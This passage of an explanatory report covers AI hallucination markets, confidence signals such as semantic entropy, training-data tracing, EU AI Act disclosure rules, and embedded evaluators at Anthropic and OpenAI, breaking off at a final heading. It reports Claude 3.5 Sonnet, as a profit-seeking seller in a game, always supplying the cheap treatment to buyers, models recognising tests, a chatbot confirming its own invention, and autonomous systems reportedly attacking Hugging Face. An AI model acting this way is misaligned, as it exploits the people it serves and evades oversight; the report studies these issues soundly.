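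Software also differs from car repair in ways that help the buyer. A software company sells much the same product to every hospital, so an error found in one is evidence for the others, whereas a mechanic can treat one customer honestly and cheat the next. The mechanic also knows whether the part was needed, but the company usually doesn't know which of its summaries are wrong, so it could advertise a very low error rate in good faith after hardly checking them.

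### Showing buyers a score

One remedy is to publish a quality score for each system. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 330 people, who judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, participants could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw each system's accuracy in testing, but a third of the bad systems had the same high score as the good ones, as if they had done well on a test that didn't resemble real use.

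The table shows how useful such a score is. The two middle columns follow from the study's design, and the last column converts participants' extra earnings into correct decisions.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a system with a high score | Extra correct decisions per ten when scores were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 1.2 |
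| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The scores helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they used one. When nine of the ten systems were lemons, three of the four with high scores were lemons too, so participants would have done better to ignore the scores and decide for themselves.

Another group saw everything they needed to identify the one good system among the ten, but still gave it only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, each person lost about 147 coins, the value of about five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this.

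Buyers in the experiment had better information than hospitals do. Participants learned after every round whether the decision had been right, yet their estimates of how many systems were lemons barely improved. The test scores were also genuine, though incomplete, whereas the dispute in Texas was about whether the advertised figure was accurate. However, real products are rarely as bad as these lemons, which were wrong so often that anyone who did the opposite of what they advised on a question with two options would be right 85% of the time.

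### Showing the work or guaranteeing the result

Two other remedies are verifiability, which lets buyers see what service they received, and liability, which makes the seller responsible for the result. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) compares them in a game with four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers can tell which. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. A solution is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market keeps 1.6.

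Under verifiability, the buyer sees which treatment the seller used and pays for it, but still doesn't know beforehand which was needed. Under liability, the seller has to solve the problem. Paid human buyers dealt with either human sellers or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to maximise the seller's income. Efficiency is the group's total income as a share of the maximum possible, and would be about 0.27 if nobody traded.

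| Sellers | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

Verifiability did not solve the problem, though in theory it should have. A seller that makes the same profit on both treatments has no reason to choose the wrong one, and buyers can see this from the prices. But Claude charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, which gave it profits of 2 and 1, and it always used the cheap one. When Erlei gave it data from the human markets, it raised the higher price to 8, which made the profits equal and attracted more buyers, but it still gave them all the cheap treatment.

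Liability restored trade but did much less to raise buyers' incomes. The four buyers who faced Claude earned a combined 7.6, compared with 6.4 if they had all stayed out, while the sellers earned 12.4. Claude had to solve every problem, but it could still charge the higher price for solving a small one.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play all the buyers and sellers. In single-round markets, every buyer traded under liability. In 16-round markets with anonymous sellers and no special instructions, verifiability lowered efficiency from 0.47 to 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no gain from trade. In an earlier experiment with people, it had raised efficiency from 0.13 to 0.34. The simulated buyers focused mainly on low prices and paid little attention to the incentives those prices gave sellers.

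These games are artificial, and a model's behaviour in one is poor evidence of how a software company would treat a hospital. But they illustrate a problem in real markets. A hospital might receive a log showing that two automatic checks had run on every summary, but be unable to judge whether those checks would catch a missing allergy. Liability avoids this problem in the game because the rules enforce it perfectly. A real hospital would first have to discover the error and then prove that it caused harm, and this is hardest for the errors that make a product a credence good.

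Disclosure worked better in another part of Erlei's experiment. Human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal, such as maximising their own income or the joint income of buyer and seller. With no other rule in force, efficiency was 0.52 when buyers could not see the chosen goal and 0.74 when they could. The game guaranteed that the disclosed goal was the real one, but outside the game someone would have to check that it was.

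### Claims that regulators can test

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dealt with an easier claim in 2025. Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a tool as 98% accurate at recognising AI-written text. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and the company had trained or tuned the underlying model only on academic writing. An order that became final in August 2025 required Workado to notify customers and bars it from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

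A customer could have found this out in an afternoon by testing the tool on 20 texts. The customer could write some of them and have a chatbot write the rest, so the origin of each would be known. A tool with 98% accuracy would make fewer than one mistake on average, and one with 53% accuracy would make about nine. Texas had no such figure to compare with the error rate Pieces advertised, and a customer could not have produced one.

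But a regulator doesn't need to run 300,000 checks itself. American advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and the EU's AI Act also sets accuracy duties for some systems in advance. The FTC applied the American rule to DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" and, according to the agency, had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The regulator could ask a company like Pieces how many summaries people had checked, how they chose them and what they counted as severe. If they had checked 30,000 summaries and found no severe errors, the evidence would support a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, but no lower.

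The investigation may have led Pieces to make changes. According to Briefly's *AI in healthcare is entering a new era of accountability*, a summary of a Fast Company article, it forced the company to examine how its models behaved in real use, and Pieces improved its models and safeguards. In September 2025 Smarter Technologies, which sells billing software to hospitals, announced that it had bought Pieces. By then Pieces' product had written more than 10 million documents, which would allow for about 100 severe errors at a rate of one in 100,000.

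The new owner, Smarter Technologies, combined the product with software that looks for diagnoses a hospital could bill for. An unsupported diagnosis in a note can raise the hospital's payment, so the insurer may have more reason than the hospital to look for it. The company's announcement gave figures for extra revenue and faster discharge summaries, but no hallucination rate. It promised that the software would draw on the whole patient record, "ensuring every note is accurate". The settlement's duty to explain accuracy figures does not cover a promise without a figure, though its general ban on misleading claims might.

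## Showing users the model's confidence and training text

A hospital that can't afford to check all 300,000 summaries would benefit if the seller told it which ones to check first. The model's developer has evidence that could help, including the probability of every word and the text the model learned from, but outsiders usually get neither. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that developers should send some of this evidence with each answer, because text alone can't show whether a model is honest.

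They call a model "honest" if it almost always answers correctly when a question has an answer, and almost always declines when there is none. This is stricter than ordinary usage, since a model that replies "I don't know" about a real but obscure trial would count as dishonest.

### What limited checking can't teach

Their central theorem concerns a supervisor, who could be a rater, a user or an AI rater. It rests on four assumptions:

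- The supervisor sees the question and the text of the answer, but no token probabilities and no record of what a search tool returned.
- The supervisor can check a claim only if the check costs no more than a fixed budget.
- Some plausible answer costs more than that to check, whether it is true or false.
- The reward in training depends only on what the supervisor observed, and so do the resulting changes to the model.

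Suppose someone asks what the Oulu trial of tarvexin found, and the model answers that the drug eased night cramps. If checking this takes an afternoon and the supervisor has five minutes, the supervisor has the same evidence and gives the same reward whether or not the trial took place, so training changes the model in the same way. An honest model would give this answer if the trial took place and decline if it didn't, but this training can't teach it to do both.

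Mason and Anand proved in Lean that the changes to the model are identical. The inference from this to "the model can't become honest" is informal and is the weak part of the argument. A model learns from many questions at once. If training penalises wrong guesses on claims that supervisors can check, the model may also guess less on claims that nobody checks, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

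The assumption about the effort of checking also covers fewer claims than it might seem to. Someone looking for a real trial will often find it in a registry within a minute, so finding nothing after five minutes is some evidence that the trial doesn't exist. The supervisor's search then gives different evidence in the two worlds. The theorem applies only where a short search would find nothing either way, as might happen with a small, unpublished trial.

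Mason and Anand also prove a simpler result about a model that has only the question to go on, and so gives each answer the same probability in both worlds. If honesty means doing the right thing at least 90% of the time, the model would have to give the true answer with a probability of 90% and decline with a probability of 90%, which adds up to 180%. The arithmetic is right, but the proof assumes that the model is identical in both worlds. Developers train models on text from the actual world, and if the trial had been published, that text might well describe it. The result therefore applies much better to events after training ended than to older facts. Releasing token probabilities wouldn't solve the problem, since they also depend only on the question and the model. Mason and Anand propose supplying outside information, such as a reliable database.

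They argue that adding more judges doesn't help if each judge sees only what the previous one passed on. That is true if the judges all have equally little time, but a senior reviewer with a free afternoon could go back and look for the trial.

Mason and Anand restrict their claims to checking after a model's release, on the grounds that people who label training data may spend unlimited time on each example. This is an odd restriction for a theorem about learning, and the assumption of unlimited time is too generous. The raters who judged story answers for Wen and colleagues had three minutes each. Users of a released model also have limited time, but they can ask the same question again and compare the answers, which the theorem leaves out.

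### How a token gets its probability

The proposed interface would send the text along with the entropy at each token, the probability of each chosen token, measures of the model's attention (how strongly it draws on each earlier token), and pointers to any documents a search tool retrieved. The main test used only the entropy, which added about 2.4% overhead to producing an answer.

Before each token, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

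p(token) = e^z(token) / (sum of e^z over all tokens).

Suppose the answer so far is "Adults should take no more than", and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: 2.0 for "40", 1.3 for "forty" and 0.2 for "80". The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 3.67 and 1.22, which add up to 12.28. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a probability, called the logprob, which is −0.51 for "40".

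Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The unit is the nat, and a choice with no uncertainty has an entropy of 0.

Because "40" and "forty" mean the same thing, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a limit of 40 milligrams, and the entropy over doses is only 0.33. Someone who saw only the 0.6 would wrongly conclude that the model was rather unsure of the dose. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that token probabilities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A widely copied mistake would also get a high probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the dose is right.

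### Tests of the interface

Mason and Anand put together 200 questions. Half had answers, some of them odd, such as the fact that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. The other half were about invented people, events and papers, or about things nobody could know, such as the future. Four models with 4 to 8 billion weights answered all 200.

Entropy separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 0.757. AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a score correctly orders a random pair of questions, one of each kind. An uninformative score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

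The researchers then calculated the effect of checking a fixed share of the answers and replacing any fabrications found with refusals. Without checks, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable. The column for random selection is calculated from that figure, on the assumption that every check succeeds.

| Answers checked | Chosen at random | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy plus citation lookup |
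|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

A person who checks 10% of the 800 answers reads 80 of them. Selecting those 80 by entropy finds about 47 errors, compared with 27 when selecting by length and 19 when selecting at random. This is a useful gain, since the model computes entropy anyway.

It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to a real product. Half of the test questions had no answer, a very different mix from what a hospital's patients ask, and Mason and Anand warn that thresholds tuned on this set won't transfer directly. The AUC is also based on whether a question was answerable, not whether the answer was wrong. The researchers labeled the answers partly with one of the four models they were testing. One researcher reviewed 80 labels and disagreed with five, or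 about 6%, which is more than the gap between entropy and length at any level.

The paper is unclear about whether high or low entropy is the warning sign of a fabrication. It describes fabrications as having low entropy in one passage and in the caption of one chart. Another caption gives plausible fabrications a high entropy, and the text treats invented citations, which have low entropy, as an exception. Given that exception, high entropy is probably the usual warning sign, but a hospital would need to know for certain before telling patients when to worry.

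Mason and Anand prefer entropy to text because they think ordinary training can't change entropy without also affecting correctness. This seems too optimistic, because if raters like a false claim, training on their approval makes the model more likely to repeat it and can lower the entropy.

Their results also show that text carries more information than they acknowledge. When they asked models how confident they were, the models reported more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with an AUC between 0.28 and 0.36. Because these reports were reliably backwards, anyone who reversed them would get an AUC between 0.64 and 0.72, not far below entropy's.

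The entropy result holds on larger models. On five other models, the largest with 671 billion weights, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, even though the service running them returned only the five most likely tokens at each step.

### Ten answers to one question

Farquhar and colleagues deal with the problem of wording by comparing whole answers. They ask a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also describes, a group's probability is its share of the answers.

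Suppose that ten answers about where the tarvexin trial took place split into seven for Oulu, two for Turku and one for Tampere. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

If all ten name Oulu, there is one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten different cities would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on token sequences. Semantic entropy works best on what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily between attempts. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

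The sorting can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a British television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put these answers in different groups and raised a false alarm. It also requires ten answers for each question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that needs less computation, in which a small classifier estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal activity, but using it requires access to the model's weights.

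The simplest version needs only text and performed about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. Users can therefore approximate it by asking again. If a model names Oulu 70% of the time, a user who got "Oulu" and asks three more times has a 66% chance of seeing at least one different city. The user has to repeat the original question in a new conversation, as Riehl and Walters did, because a chatbot may confirm its own invention when asked about it, as one did for Schwartz.

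### Errors that repeat

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose an error that it makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that kept the same meaning over 15 further attempts. Semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Much of that drop follows from how the errors were selected, since answers that never vary in meaning have an entropy near zero. More worryingly, the consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, while the errors that varied did.

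A second model may help detect a model's consistent errors. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues also ran the first model's answers through a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. A classifier trained on a large Llama model's activity detected a smaller Qwen model's consistent errors better than one trained on Qwen's own activity (an AUC of 0.87 against 0.83). An outsider could do this using any second model with public weights, given enough answers already marked right or wrong.

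Long answers are a further problem. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first fabricated claim in a run of fabrications with the later ones in four Qwen models. There were nearly four times as many later fabrications, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. Once an answer says a trial took place in Oulu, the model continues from that premise, and it may give much the same number of patients and result each time. A user who wants to test such details should ask whether there was a trial at all, without mentioning Oulu.

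### What raters don't know about the model

Asking a model the same question repeatedly also shows roughly what it had learned before further training, which raters normally can't see. For example, a rater can confirm the year tarvexin was approved, but not whether the model had learned it.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk reported by The Decoder that this ignorance can cause hallucinations. In one stage of training, developers train a model to imitate good answers to questions. Suppose the question is what the film about Han Solo is called, and the answer is "Solo". A model that already has that fact learns to state what it knows, but a model that lacks it learns to produce a title anyway. The answer is correct in both cases, so the person who wrote or approved it has no way to tell whether the model already had the fact.

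*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same argument about imitation in general. People state what they know with confidence, so a model that copies them without having their knowledge guesses and sounds just as sure. Training with rewards can correct this by penalizing overconfidence, but only if someone catches the model's mistakes and the penalty for wrong guesses is large enough.

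*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) provides the most direct support. It compares models whose training differed only in the labels on unfamiliar questions. A model trained to give the correct answers to these questions made more false statements as test questions became less familiar, whereas one trained to reply "I don't know" gave that reply more often. This also counts against a pessimistic reading of Mason and Anand's theorem, since the second model also declined questions outside its training set.

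Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that training a model on facts it doesn't know can make it less accurate on facts it does. They classed a fact as unknown if Google's PaLM 2 never produced it in many attempts, then trained the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. When they trained it only on unknown facts until it had memorised them all, its accuracy on other facts it had known well was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when they stopped training early. With early stopping, unknown facts in a mixture did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them by then.

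A later experiment suggests that this happens because new facts interfere with similar old ones, not because the model learns to guess. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage and then taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". All of these facts were new to the models, so a habit of guessing should have formed either way. But a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the same number about places with codes lowered it by 4 at most.

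The two explanations are compatible. Kaplan and colleagues counted errors on facts the model used to know, while Schulman was mainly concerned with facts it never knew. A model might also treat a string of random characters as a special kind of question, so a habit of guessing on those strings wouldn't carry over to the Milan example. Kaplan and colleagues' remedy, which penalises the model for drifting from its earlier predictions, reduced the damage from about 15 points to 2 in the main experiment, but they didn't design it to make a model answer "I don't know". To train a model to do that, a developer could test which facts it knows and use "I don't know" as the correct answer for the rest, which a rater can't do without the developer's help.

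### Searching the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets anyone search the training text of OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The training data for the largest model it covers contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all of that for every answer would be impractical, so the researchers built an index in advance. It lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The software finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list where it could be, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

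OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text. It keeps those with the rarest combinations of words, about 23 for an answer of average length. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping stretches, and ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation. The search took 4.46 seconds on average. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and showed pages that contain it, often with a link to the original website.

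As Liu and colleagues warn, a match doesn't prove that the statement is true or that the page caused the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from many other pages that worded it differently. Other methods try to estimate how much each document influenced an answer, but they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

The absence of a match is also weak evidence, because the tool finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, and on passages longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Paraphrasing would presumably cause the same problem in prose. For the Oulu trial, a user would learn most by opening the matched pages to see whether any was about tarvexin.

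Any company that has its own model's training data could use the tool without publishing the whole collection. But users would see extracts, which could expose copyrighted text and personal information.

### What companies let outsiders see

People who use a chatbot's app don't see token probabilities. Businesses that build on a model can sometimes get them through the developer's programming interface, but less often with newer models.

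At OpenAI, the obstacle to showing log probabilities (logprobs) is the models that reason before they answer. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although one of them still got logprobs from GPT-5.1. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* confirms only that support for such settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

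Google introduced the feature for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box", which overstates what a list of likely next words can reveal. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had worked with Gemini 3 and 3.1 and then stopped. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user, J_Kvt, reported getting no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but still getting them from the older 2.5 Flash. These reports concern particular models, and either company could restore the feature or remove it from others.

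Outsiders can mostly only guess at the companies' reasons. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user suspects that OpenAI wants to hide details of how its models use special tokens. Companies may also fear imitation, because a competitor can learn more about a model from a list of probabilities than from a single chosen word. There may also be a technical reason. If a reasoning model has already settled on Oulu in its hidden notes, the probability of "Oulu" in the final answer will be close to 1, however uncertain the model was at the start, so displaying this figure would mislead people.

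Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can compute its token probabilities directly. People who use such a model through a cloud service may not be able to see them. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) used five of these models through a service that returned empty logprob fields on every call.

Mason and Anand also consider a compromise in which the company keeps the raw numbers to itself and marks some answers as risky. The marks would be easier for users to understand, but users would have to trust them, much as hospitals had to trust the error rate that Pieces advertised.

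### Confidence on the screen

There is little direct evidence on whether ordinary users judge answers better when they see a measure like semantic entropy. At present they see the model's wording, which is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Sadi and colleagues asked five models 142 factual questions, each in a clear form and in a form with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedges were too rare to be much use for spotting errors, with an AUC of only 0.56 (0.5 is chance).

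A better confidence score wouldn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Showing DeepMind's raters fairly well-calibrated confidence scores beside the AI rater's verdicts made them worse at judging the sentences the AI rater got wrong. In the IBM study, accurate highlights of false claims didn't help readers.

Semantic entropy also can't produce accurate highlights. Suppose a warning appears on 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.79 allows. If 5% of claims are false, then out of 1,000 claims the warning marks 30 of the 50 false ones and 190 of the 950 true ones. About six out of seven warnings would be false alarms, and users might soon ignore them. If half of the claims were false, just as half of the questions in Mason and Anand's test were unanswerable, three out of four warnings would be right.

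The same signal would be more useful to a hospital pharmacist with time to check some of the chatbot's answers. The pharmacist would find 30 of the 50 errors by checking the 220 marked claims, but only about 11 by checking 220 claims chosen at random. The danger is that people may take claims without a warning as approved. The woman with weak kidneys would probably see no warning beside her dose, because the model would give the usual limit of 40 milligrams every time.

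## EU disclosure rules and evaluators inside AI companies

Developers can easily withdraw evidence they have offered. Some businesses that got token probabilities from Gemini later reported losing access to them, and had no right to demand them back. A government can create such rights, as the European Union has done with its AI Act. A developer can also agree to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026.

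### What the AI Act makes companies disclose

The Act calls a model such as GPT-6 Astra a "general-purpose AI model". Under Article 53, its developer must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of weights, the computing power used in training, the origin and selection of the training data, and how the developer tested the model, with the results.

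A company that builds the model into its own product receives less information. The documentation required by Annex XII covers the model's intended tasks, the format and length of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Article 53 also requires this documentation to give the company a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but neither the article nor the annex mentions an error rate. A hospital that builds a chatbot could receive a general warning about inaccurate answers without being told how often they occur.

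The Act sets stricter rules on accuracy for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts emergency patients or screens job applicants. Article 15 requires suppliers to declare their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could lower accuracy. A chatbot that advises patients on doses might fall under these rules as a medical device, but one that only gives opening hours would not.

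None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

| Who receives the information | What they receive | Provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Office, on request | Technical documentation, including test results | Article 53, Annex XI | Applies |
| Companies building on a model | Capabilities, limitations, type and origin of data | Article 53, Annex XII | Applies |
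| The public | A summary of the training content | Article 53 | Applies |
| People using a chatbot | Notice that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Article 50 | Applies |
| Deployers of high-risk systems in listed uses | Instructions with declared accuracy | Articles 13 and 15 | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| Deployers of high-risk AI in regulated products | Instructions with declared accuracy | Articles 13 and 15 | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

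The duties in Article 53 began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they had already released in the EU. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare the first two sets of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

When the accuracy rule takes effect, suppliers will have to give hospitals an accuracy figure, for which hospitals now depend on advertising. But Article 15 largely lets suppliers choose the measure, so two products could both be declared 99% accurate on different measures. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks, which would help more than only requiring suppliers to declare a number.

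### The Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from developers. If that is not enough to judge whether a developer has complied, Article 92 lets the Commission or independent experts it appoints evaluate the model, with access that can include the source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. Article 93 lets it require a developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

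Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine for refusing access to a model or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that gives the AI Office a flattering account of its tests therefore risks a fine.

The EU's AI Act does not set a maximum hallucination rate for general-purpose models. A developer that accurately documents a high rate has met its duty to document. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk, and developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires every signatory to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.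 A hallucination such as an invented drug trial would not normally count as any of these.

The Commission must also keep trade secrets confidential. If the AI Office found that a model often gave wrong drug doses, it could press the developer for changes, but patients who ask it about doses might never see the evidence.

### One answer in OpenAI's training summary

The summary of the training content is the only document required by Article 53 that patients can read. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and follows the Commission's form. OpenAI ticked the highest box for the amount of text, "More than 10 trillion tokens", which covers both 11 trillion and 100 trillion.

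One question calls for a summary of the most relevant domain names from which OpenAI's software collected pages. The answer names no domains but lists "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories, legal and government resources", document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals.

In its template, the Commission asks large companies to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each. A pharmacist could check that list for the medicines regulator's website or a site that sells fake cures. OpenAI's answer gives the pharmacist nothing to verify, because its description would fit almost any large collection of web pages. On a plain reading, the answer falls short of the template, and the Commission now has the power to ask for more.

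Readers can partly check some of the other answers. OpenAI names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source of text. Anyone can search the archive for a page about tarvexin, but finding one would not show that OpenAI kept it after filtering. OpenAI also names GPTBot, its own program for collecting web pages. A website's owner can look for GPTBot's visits in the site's records, but a visit shows only that OpenAI could have used a page.

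OpenAI gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Somebody else must have collected the earliest material, and OpenAI doesn't say who in the summary.

The most interesting disclosure for accuracy is that OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models to produce some of Astra's training data. If one of these models invented a trial in Oulu and OpenAI's filters missed it, Astra could have learned the false information in training. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate this risk without knowing how much of this text the company used and what subjects it covered.

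People can also plant false information. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, warn about "data voids", subjects on which so little has been published that a hostile group can become the most authoritative source. Outsiders might notice such a source in a list of domains, but a list of categories would hide it.

The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights, not for checking facts. Even a complete list of domains would show only where a claim might have come from, whereas users can search OLMo's published training data for the exact words.

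### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A dangerous model could do damage inside the company before release, and the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's autonomous systems had recently attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

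In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it would give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems with nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises.

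OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four agreements, each narrower than Anthropic's with METR.

| Evaluator | What it studies | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Most internal tools and systems | Its risk assessments, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with confidential details redacted |
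| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model, samples of its work and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal activity | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

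Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. They can talk to some employees, but they can't publish what they hear unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had failed for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before it could tell the public. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

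Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees about the access, and in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* it calls its own "not comparable" to an employee's.

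NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Von Arx has a good point about messages, because evaluators can't ask for documents about a problem they don't know exists.

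### What Anthropic's public report left out

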